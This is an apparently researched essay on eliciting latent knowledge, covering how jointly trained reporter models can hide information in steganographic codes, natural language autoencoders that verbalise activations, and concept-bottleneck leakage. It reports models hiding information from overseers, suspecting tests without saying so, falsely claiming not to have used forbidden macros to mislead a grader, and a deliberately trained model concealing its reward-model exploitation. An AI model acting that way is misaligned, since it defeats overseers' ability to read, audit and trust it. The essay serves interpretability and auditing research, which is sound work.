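Codes form most easily when both models can change. Researchers who train AI systems to communicate had seen this problem before the contest. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a game in which a speaker sees two pictures and sends a message about one of them, and a listener has to pick that picture. When the speaker learned only from the game's reward, its messages worked but were not natural language.

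In another of their designs, a captioning model with frozen weights wrote twenty candidate captions, and training affected only the choice among them. This keeps the language fluent but leaves room for a code, because choosing among twenty different captions can carry up to 4.3 bits, and the listener needs only one bit to pick between two pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues called it *pragmatic drift* when models trained together develop conventions that people do not share, even though the language is fluent and fits the picture.

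They tried a listener that learned alongside the speaker and one they trained beforehand and then kept fixed, which they expected to cause less drift. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) states that a fixed listener largely prevents drift in meaning, but that a speaker can still exploit statistical anomalies in the listener's behaviour. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021), for example, speakers exploited overconfident listeners and picked up conventions that failed with other listeners. Speakers trained with an ensemble of listeners avoided this drift. So a code can arise even when only one model is learning, though a fixed listener limits the reporter to patterns the listener already responds to.

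Keeping the auxiliary model fixed would also create a problem in the vault. If it were trained only on the ordinary use of words, an honest report of a theft hidden by a hacked camera would mislead it about what the video shows, as it would a person. The auxiliary model has to learn from examples which videos accompany such reports, but that training could also teach it codes.

### Stopping early and staying close to the start

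Developers rarely train a model until it reaches the lowest possible loss, so a code that would be best in theory may never appear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues said that starting from a model already trained to write coherent summaries prevented immediate steganography. They thought enough optimisation would probably lead to it eventually, but they had not seen this in their runs.

They also used a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the activations fully determine a reporter's answers, the penalty equals the average surprisal of those answers under the starting model.

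In the toy example, suppose the starting model says "yes" to each unsettled question with probability 0.9, regardless of the activations. The penalty is then 6.9 bits for the sign code, which says "no" far more often than the starting model does. It is only 1.9 bits for the honest reporter. With a weight β on the penalty, the net rewards are:

- sign code: 4 − 6.9β
- honest reporter: 1.9 − 1.9β
- threshold code: 1.9 − 1.9β

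When β is between about 0.42 and 1, the honest reporter does better than both the sign code and the starting model, which has a net reward of 0. But it only ties with the threshold code, because both say "yes" equally often. Even this assumes that the auxiliary model can fully use honest answers and that every bit is equally valuable. The penalty on high-entropy exchanges that Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested also doesn't favor honest answers over the threshold code, because the two have the same entropy.

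The result would change if the starting model already answered unsettled questions honestly, because the penalty would then favour honesty. But developers with such a model would already have most of what they wanted from the reporter.

### ARC's judgement and the entrants' replies

In the contest, ARC awarded a prize or an honourable mention depending on how much the counterexample to a proposal had to assume. ARC believed that variable wording and unsettled questions can essentially always be used to hide information, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that simple encoding could defeat. It considered the harder encoding a substantial further assumption, because the models must be able to turn messages into plausible worlds efficiently. It gave prizes to proposals that failed only under this more pessimistic assumption.

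One entrant responded in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, a post that develops a design for an AI system that takes notes in human terms while it plans. The entrant accepts that hidden information is the design's biggest flaw. To reduce the dark-side-of-the-moon problem, the entrant suggests training the model to give a completely uninformative reply when it judges the input irrelevant to the task.

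The entrant proposed countering the harder encoding by training several models from different starting weights and on somewhat different data, then having each read notes written by the others. The models should share the ordinary meanings of words, but each would probably have its own code, so the hidden part of a note would be nonsense to another model. The entrant also proposed a few "free bits" outside language, for important information that the system cannot put into human terms. Researchers could then focus on working out what those few bits mean.

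A follow-up by the same entrant, *note taking without hidden messages*, points out that swapping notes could stop working if the models continue to train together, because they would eventually settle on a shared code. It suggests training each model to write notes that both the other model and an earlier copy of itself would be likely to write. For a message m from the first model, the loss would look something like:

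L(m) = −(ln p̂₁(m) + ln p₂(m))

Here p̂₁ is the probability that the earlier copy of the first model assigns to the message, and p₂ is the probability that the second model assigns to it. If both probabilities are one half, the loss is 1.4. If p₂ is instead one in a thousand, the loss rises to 7.6. A code that only one model uses would therefore have a higher loss than ordinary language.

This depends on the two models developing different codes, and the entrant acknowledged that some ways of hiding information might be natural enough for both to find. The reward for usefulness is also still needed, because two human simulators would agree with each other too. The entrant also worried that this training might remove the hidden messages but leave most of the machinery that produced them, so the codes could return very quickly once training rewarded informative notes again.

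## Training a model to describe activations in plain language

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a working version of the contest's most common proposal, in which a second model guesses the predictor's activations from the reports. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation from a target model and writes a short explanation of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. The researchers trained the pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original.

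Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had already proposed a similar design in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens, and Roger later advised the Anthropic project. Slava Chalnev independently built another version at about the same time as Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who had found a counterexample to one of the outsourcing designs for ELK, co-wrote the Anthropic paper.

### Where an NLA departs from the contest designs

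An NLA is trained with L_aux from the contest objective but without L_answers, the error on questions that people can answer. In an NLA, L_aux is the reconstructor's error.

| | Contest proposal | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Forecasts the vault video | Target language model |
| Reporter | Answers questions | Verbaliser, which writes an open description |
| Auxiliary model | Uses the answers and the video | Reconstructor, which uses only the explanation |
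| What ties reports to human meaning | Labelled answers to settled questions | A readable starting point and a penalty for leaving it |

*The vault version of the proposal compared with the 2026 method.*

Not needing a question helps when researchers don't know what to ask, which is common at the start of an investigation. Activation oracles, described in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, instead learn from labelled examples to answer researchers' questions. The contest objective also uses some labels. In the vault example, they determined six of the ten answers, but they don't determine any sentence in an NLA explanation.

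The reconstructor does not receive the text that the target model was processing, whereas the auxiliary model in the vault also received the video. The verbaliser can therefore earn reward by quoting the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some verbatim quotations. The verbaliser cannot copy everything, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts, but this kind of copying could become more common with enough training.

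### Building the two models

Both halves begin as copies of the target model. Before its first layer, a language model turns each input token into a vector called an embedding. The verbaliser's prompt asks for four or five short passages describing a vector, and contains a placeholder token where that vector should go. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser then writes its explanation one token at a time, without receiving the conversation that the activation came from.

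The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the explanation inside a fixed prompt, then estimates the original activation by applying a learned linear map plus a constant to its own final activation. Most of the Claude NLAs use activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target model.

An untrained copy is a poor verbaliser because it has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. In early experiments, its explanations were nonsense. The runs described earlier, in which the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose, started from an untrained copy.

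The researchers therefore gave both models a *warm start*, a round of training on ready-made explanations. They cut off ordinary texts at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, describe each shortened text. The verbaliser learned to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description.

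Claude Opus 4.5 was told to imagine a language model reading the text and to list the four or five features that would matter most for predicting what came next, rather than write a plain summary. One text, about a purge at the Korean royal court, broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude described the historical style and the sequence of events, and ended by saying that the name of the dynasty had to be completed.

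These descriptions are guesses, since Opus 4.5 saw the text but not the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They tried to limit the problem by using mostly web-style text, because with conversations Opus 4.5 would also have had to guess what an AI assistant was thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a pair warm-started on deliberately false descriptions can reconstruct activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

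### One step of training

After the warm start, training uses no more descriptions from Opus 4.5. Each step goes as follows:

1. The researchers draw a batch of activations that they have collected by running the target model on a large body of text.
2. The verbaliser writes several different explanations of each activation.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each explanation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its guesses closer to the originals. This is ordinary regression, with the explanations as inputs and the activations as targets.
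5. Training adjusts the verbaliser to make explanations with accurate reconstructions more likely.

If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. Regression does not work for it, because its output is a sequence of separate words and nobody knows which words would have been best. For the NLAs of open models, the researchers used a method that compares explanations of the same activation with each other. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20, training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

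Each training step computes the verbaliser's reward with the reconstructor held fixed. But the two models adapt to each other over many steps, so they could develop private codes.

The second part of the reward is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty mentioned earlier. It compares the explanations the verbaliser now writes with those it would have written after the warm start:

D_KL(now ‖ start) = Σ p_now(z) log₂ [p_now(z) / p_start(z)]

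The sum runs over all possible explanations z of one activation, and p gives the probability that the verbaliser writes z. The verbaliser is trained to maximise

−log ‖h − ĥ‖² − β × D_KL(now ‖ start)

on average, where β sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm means that halving the error earns the same reward whether the error was large or small.

The penalty is very effective against gibberish but much weaker against a code made of ordinary words. Suppose the warm-started verbaliser would choose each of two synonyms half the time, and the trained one always chooses the first. The divergence for that token is 1 bit. If the trained verbaliser instead always writes a meaningless token that originally had a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 20 bits, and a hundred such tokens would add up to about 2,000 bits.

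Even with the penalty, writing quality declined steadily during training. Some of this decline may come from the logarithm in the reward. The researchers had added the logarithm because a few extremely large activations in one open model produced extreme errors. They later began scaling every activation to the same length, which eliminated the problem. In informal tests without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better at the same level of reconstruction accuracy.

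### The reconstruction score and its cost

A squared error is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE). They compare the reconstructor with a guesser that ignores the explanation and always gives the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose that guessing the average activation every time gives a squared error of 0.50. If the reconstructor's error is 0.33 after the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.33/0.50 = 0.34. If later training reduces the error to 0.15, the FVE rises to 0.70. All activations are scaled to the same length, so the score doesn't reflect any information carried by their original lengths.

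These invented errors give realistic scores. The warm start typically produced an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the paper's finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling added about the same amount.

For Gemma-3-27B, a 27-billion-parameter open model from Google, the reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took a day and a half on sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or about 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. Other developers can train at this scale, and several have trained NLAs of their own. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports that the FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps on a newer open model.

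Such scores are comparable only if they use the same baseline. Replacing the average guess above with one whose squared error was 0.75 would raise the score for the same reconstructions from 0.70 to 0.80. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, which describes another open version, cautions that a different common baseline would raise that version's score by about ten percentage points.

Running a finished NLA also takes a lot of compute. The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered much longer transcripts impractical, which rules out reading every token while a large model is in training. But auditors may not need to read every position. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated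 4.7 million explanations with the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They counted a success when at least one explanation mentioned the threat an auditor was looking for. On three of their four datasets, explaining 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the structure of the chat, kept about 96% of the success rate from explaining all of them.

Within a training run, explanations became more informative as FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information that an activation could be expected to contain, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The relationship between FVE and informativeness was less clear across models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training but did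 best on four of the five tests, perhaps because the target models differ.

### What a good reconstruction can leave out

Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* shows that a pair can reconstruct activations well while missing what a reader most wants to know. He worked with the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For the warm start, he trained the verbaliser on about 50,000 examples of answering questions about a text or predicting the words around an activation. He then trained both halves for 4,000 steps, with four candidate descriptions per activation, and rewarded them for a high cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

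He also used a KL penalty, but measured it against the original language model, which received only the text of the description. That favours text that is probable under that model. Anthropic's penalty compares the explanation with what the warm-started verbaliser would have written about the same activation, so it can also discourage a fluent explanation that has drifted to another subject.

Reconstructed activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. Chalnev also generated descriptions of 1,000 activations and rebuilt an activation from each description. In 95.7% of cases, the rebuilt activation was closer to its own original than to any of the other 999. The descriptions were specific enough to identify activations, but they often had the details wrong. For example, when the target model's input was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the verbaliser described Sarah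 giving away marbles.

The verbaliser left out more serious information on arithmetic. Chalnev gave the target model expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. The verbaliser mostly named common numbers such as 5, 10 or 12, regardless of the calculation. A linear probe at the same position found the first digit of the answer every time on problems of medium difficulty, so the target had already computed something about the answer that the verbaliser did not report. The reward may explain this omission, because the topic and form of a text probably affect many entries of an activation, while the digit of an answer may affect only a few.

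Chalnev concluded that this training rewards any description that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and that guessing the surrounding text is an easy way to produce one. He also pointed out that once a verbaliser has guessed the text, it can infer other things from it. If the verbaliser had reported 28, it might have read the answer from the activation or calculated four times seven itself.

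### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

Because of these weaknesses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used explanations mainly to form hypotheses, which they checked by other means. They looked for themes that recurred across several tokens and gave little weight to individual details, many of which were false.

Their most convincing case began with a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, a user who wrote only in English mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

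They then counted mentions of languages in the explanations of five conversations that had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be treating the user as a foreigner writing in English. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply accidentally left untranslated. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

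Finding the faulty data supports the NLA's explanations in a way that a high FVE could not, because the data existed whether or not the NLA was right. It is also hard to think of a question that someone would have asked in advance and that would have revealed the same clue.

In a second case, Opus 4.6 solved an arithmetic problem with a code tool the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers thought it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to mislead anyone. A separate method, which traces how the model's internal features affect its output, confirmed that the model had computed the answer in advance and relied on that more than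 on the tool's result.

### Changing an explanation to change behaviour

The reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, including text that researchers have edited. They can therefore test whether the words in an explanation correspond to something that affects the target model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before Opus 4.6 had written the next line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and rebuilt activations from the old and new explanations. They subtracted one activation from the other and added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house".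 The method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

A weakness of this experiment is that adding "mouse" to an activation may simply make a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers brought a penalty, then applied the resulting difference to the activation at a single token of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name any number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward.

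These results are also some evidence that the verbaliser and the reconstructor were not using "reward" and "penalty" as a private code. If the words had been arbitrary signals, there would be no reason to expect that swapping them would move the target's behaviour in the direction their ordinary meanings suggest. This evidence covers only a few words in two artificial settings, and the second setting was fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce the model's preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public interface.

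### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test a model by putting it in invented situations, such as one where it learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that it could blackmail him. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would otherwise. Claude models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without writing it down.

To look for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each reply by Opus 4.6 and generated an explanation for each token. Another model judged whether any of the explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 judgements by hand and agreed with 97% of them. One positive explanation was enough to flag the whole transcript, so if one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test for no reason, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly flagged.

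Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Anthropic's chat service. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

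Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tried to change its belief and see whether the measured rate changed too. On six evaluations, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

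The measure tracks the model's suspicion in these tests but does not show how strong that suspicion is. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model stated its suspicion outright. A sample of fifty random tokens often missed the short passage where the model stated it, and even explanations of tokens next to that passage did not mention a test.

Anthropic used NLAs in this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes a training task that forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model had not written this anywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to check for unspoken test awareness in later audits.

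### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

An audit with a known answer gives a better idea of how much an NLA helps. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers describe a game in which one team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and three of four other teams discovered the objective. It was to get high scores from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, even when the model had learned that those scores were wrong.

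The NLA study used a version of this model built on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor had to discover that the model's odd behaviours came from exploiting biases it had learned about.

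The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the earlier game. It could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, search the training data, or use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a fixed set of features. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports, using instructions that the researchers had adjusted so that its grades would match their judgement of 22 reports.

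Anthropic reported that, without access to the training data, auditors found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found explanations describing this as a known bias of reward models. NLAs did not help auditors find significantly more of the individual odd behaviours. When the auditor could search only the early training data, it often found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the NLA did not help further.

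An auditor with an NLA still failed more than 80% of the time, and success depended on which layer the NLA read. The NLA used in the audit read a layer just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from NLAs that read a later layer included particular biases but not reward models, so they would not have revealed the cause.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It might have added the connection to reward models itself when an activation contained only information about chocolate and recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the result as a sign that NLA training draws out the model's knowledge, but it matters to an auditor whether the model was using that knowledge at the time.

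Torrielli and colleagues tested a simpler case in which the verbaliser could not have learned the secret in training. They used verbalisers that Anthropic had trained for the original models to read the activations of twelve models, each trained to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. The explanations included the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. At positions where the prompt was identical and contained none of the three words, they included the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time, and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the verbaliser and the prompt were the same for all three words, the difference must have come from the activations.

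## Choosing which questions may be asked and how they may be answered

A reporter can hide information only where the rules give it a choice about what to say. Many entrants in the ELK contest therefore tried to reduce its choices by limiting either the form of its answers or the questions people may ask. These limits also restrict what an honest reporter can say.

### Limits on answers and questions

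The simplest limit is a fixed set of answers. If the reporter must choose among k answers, each choice carries at most log₂ k bits, whatever code the two models share. Ten yes/no answers carry at most 10 bits, whereas the sixteen phrasings per answer in the earlier example allowed 40 bits in the phrasing alone. The drawback is that people have to think of the right question first. A person would think to ask "Did someone come in through the roof?" only if they already suspected the roof, but they could ask "How did the robber get in?" without guessing.

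The Alignment Research Center also received proposals to keep full sentences but remove everything except their meaning. A separate model could do this by rewriting each answer in a standard form before the auxiliary model reads it. Designers would have to decide what counts as meaning. Shortening "the diamond is almost certainly on the pedestal" to "the diamond is on the pedestal" removes wording that could carry hidden information, but it also removes the uncertainty the reporter expressed. Rewriting also would not correct a false answer.

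Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested penalties instead of fixed rules. Under a length penalty, each token lowers the reward, so the reporter keeps the tokens that most reduce the auxiliary model's error. Those tokens may belong to a code, since a code can pack more information into each token than plain English. The auxiliary reward encourages answers that the video does not determine, so an entropy penalty partly cancels it. The entropy penalty also does not favour honesty over the threshold code.

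They modelled their penalty for unnatural exchanges on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Here the second network would compare the models' questions and answers with human ones, and the models would lose reward whenever it could tell them apart. If this network is given only the exchange, it can catch gibberish and odd questions but not a fluent false answer. If it is also given the video, it will learn what people say about such videos, and people who see a diamond on the pedestal say that the diamond is there. The penalty would then fall on an honest report of a hidden theft and not on the human simulator's answer.

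Designers can also drop questions unrelated to the task, such as those about the dark side of the moon, but someone has to decide which ones are related. A van parked outside the building might be unrelated to the diamond, or it might be the only sign of a robbery. Questions about tampering have to stay regardless.

### What happens when people ask only what they can check

The strictest version of this idea is to ask only settled questions, which leaves six of the ten yes/no questions in the example. The honest reporter, the human simulator and a reporter that would otherwise encode hidden information all have to give the same six answers. The auxiliary model could already work out those answers from the video, so each reporter adds 0 bits. This restriction removes the side information, but the auxiliary model can then no longer reward the honest reporter more than the human simulator, which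 was the reason for using it.

Suppose the designers now allow one unsettled question, whose true answer is "yes" with probability 0.9. An honest reporter scores 0.47 bits, and the human simulator still scores zero. A reporter that uses its answer to encode the sign of an activation entry scores 1 bit.

| Unsettled questions allowed | Human simulator | Honest reporter | Sign code | Lead of the code over honesty |
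|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.9 | 4 | 2.1 |

*Bits added to the video when every answer is a plain "yes" or "no". Illustrative figures.*

Honest answers have no advantage over dishonest ones, however many questions are allowed. An honest answer can add something to the video only if a person could not have worked it out, and then the person can't detect a made-up answer either. So the questions on which honesty matters are the same ones whose answers can carry side information.

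Designers can still shrink the code's lead by making the true answers harder to predict, but even when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, honesty only ties with the code. To get an even split on "Has the diamond been stolen?", designers would need hidden thefts in half of the training situations. If they staged the thefts themselves, they would know the answers and could label those situations directly, and the training would cover only the kinds of theft that people know how to stage.

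Small answer sets help here too. Suppose the question "Where is the diamond?" has four possible answers: the pedestal, with probability 0.9, and three other places that are equally likely. An honest answer conveys 0.63 bits on average, while a code can send 2 bits, which is 1.37 bits more. In the yes/no version, the difference is only 0.53 bits.

Restricting the questions used in training doesn't stop people from asking other questions later. They can still ask a reporter trained only on settled questions whether someone has stolen the diamond when the camera watching it has been hacked. The reporter will answer, but its training didn't favor the truth over what a person would believe.

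In the question-and-answer design by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, forbidding a question can also make the forecast less accurate, because it removes information the forecast might have used.

### Concept bottleneck models

Image recognition researchers have measured the effects of making a model work through a fixed list of human concepts. In a concept bottleneck model that identifies birds, for example, the concept predictor estimates whether each concept on the list, such as black wings or a hooked beak, is present in an image. The label predictor then names the species from those estimates alone. A person can inspect the estimates and correct a wrong one, which may change the predicted species.

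The concept predictor corresponds to the reporter, and the label predictor to the auxiliary model. When researchers train the two jointly, they minimise a weighted sum of the error on the concepts and the error on the species, which has the same form as the contest objective. The main difference is that every concept has a known correct label in training.

Even so, the concept estimates often carry more than they should, a problem that researchers call information leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it by how much the model outperforms the best predictor that uses the true concepts:

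leakage = max(accuracy from predicted concepts − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with concepts irrelevant to the task, which was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed every four and five from the data. The true answer to both was therefore always "no", so knowing it couldn't raise accuracy above 50%. But the label predictor reached 69% using the concept predictor's probabilities, so leakage added 19 percentage points.

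The researchers finished training the concept predictor before introducing the odd-or-even task, so its training didn't reward encoding hidden information. But its probabilities depended on how closely each image resembled a four or a five, which also gave some information about which digit it was. The label predictor learned to use the difference between, say, a 1% "no" and a 3% "no". Training the reporter separately therefore doesn't prevent leakage if its answers contain more detail than a person would interpret.

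### Hard and soft answers

A model can pass on probabilities, called *soft* concepts, or only "present" or "absent", called *hard* concepts, which correspond to plain yes/no answers. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain the difference with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail, so true answers about those two concepts cannot distinguish them. A soft model can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and do the opposite for dogs. The label predictor then identifies the animal correctly, while the concept estimates remain nearly correct.

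Havasi and colleagues measured this on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. They trained one soft model with the concept error given a hundredth of the weight of the species error. It identified the species correctly for 82.1% of the images but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1%, compared with 68.0% for a hard model. Correcting the concepts by hand made the jointly trained soft models less accurate, because each correction erased some of the leaked information.

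In exchange, the hard model had a lower species accuracy of 79.5%. Part of the gap came from predicting each concept separately, which can produce impossible combinations such as fur and scales on the same animal. When Havasi and colleagues let each prediction depend on the concepts already predicted, species accuracy rose to 81.7% and the share of images with every concept predicted correctly rose to 81.4%.

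In later experiments, hard answers reduced accuracy even less. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared otherwise similar hard and soft models on three image datasets and found the hard ones 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate. Park then added a hidden variable to represent typical combinations of concepts. In photographs of faces, for example, a person wearing earrings is more likely to be wearing a necklace, because people tend to wear both when they dress up. The label predictor still received only binary concepts, but the new model was more accurate than the standard soft one on all three datasets, and Park found no leakage in it.

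| Dataset | Soft | Hard | Hard, with typical combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

*Accuracy on the final label in Park's experiments. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.*

Hard yes/no answers can together carry more information than anyone intended. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of digits into "yes" and "no" groups along random lines that meant nothing to a person. A model given one of these hard labels could tell odd digits from even ones 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 78% with a hundred hard labels and to 92% with soft versions of the same hundred. Designers who restrict a reporter to yes/no answers therefore also have to limit the number of questions.

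These results are encouraging for small answer sets, but they apply only partly to the vault. Labels keep a hard concept close to its meaning during training, but an unsettled question has no label, so a plain "yes" or "no" answer to it can be as arbitrary as the sign code.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Leakage gets worse when the list omits something the task depends on. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. They gave one model a list with only two concepts, "the first number is positive" and "the second number is positive". When those two answers differ, which happens half the time, the result depends only on the third number.

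The researchers compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A network using the two true concepts scored 0.875. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two concept estimates must have carried information about the third number. Adding a spare, unlabelled slot for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the slot did not consistently capture the third number and sometimes held information about the first two.

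The permitted answers never give an auxiliary model all the information it needs to guess activations, because no list of human questions covers everything an activation contains. Designers could choose a narrower task for which the permitted answers are enough, but the reward would then cover fewer of the facts they want the reporter to reveal.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the list is incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a model designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of species. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts identified 73.3%, and its concept estimates were about as accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the additional part supplies what the concepts lack, while information about each concept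 stays in the place where a person can correct it. The first condition is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here Y is the species, X the image, C the true concepts and R the additional part. I(Y; R | C) is the information that R gives about Y when C is known. The condition requires R to be about as informative as the whole image once the concepts are known.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss term that penalizes mistakes the model makes when given the true concepts. Corrections by hand then improved the leaky model's predictions. The leaky model also used the concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage. For each species, the two shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting weights.

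The argument is persuasive for birds, where a partial explanation plus a correct species is often good enough. It is weaker for the vault because the added loss needs the true concepts, which nobody has for unsettled questions. Also, if information about a theft reaches the auxiliary model through the unlabelled numbers, the reporter can keep saying the diamond is safe without losing any reward.

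A low leakage score does not prove that a bottleneck works, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, each trained once. Two that represent each concept with a richer set of numbers had about twice the leakage of a standard model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise criticizes such representations because they tend to amplify leakage. An energy-based design scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. An auxiliary model that ignores the reporter would have a similarly low score.

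### Asking questions about activations

Language model researchers face a similar choice between asking specific questions and requesting an open description. Activation oracles answer specific questions. In the *Activation Oracles* study, researchers from Anthropic and several other groups trained a copy of the target model on prompts that contained a question and some placeholder tokens. After the copy's second layer, they added an activation v from the target to the copy's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

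h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

They used about a million training examples of three kinds:

- questions about instructions that the target had received and the oracle had not, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- yes/no questions about texts from seven labelled datasets, such as "Is this sentiment positive?"
- requests to predict up to twenty tokens before or after the activations

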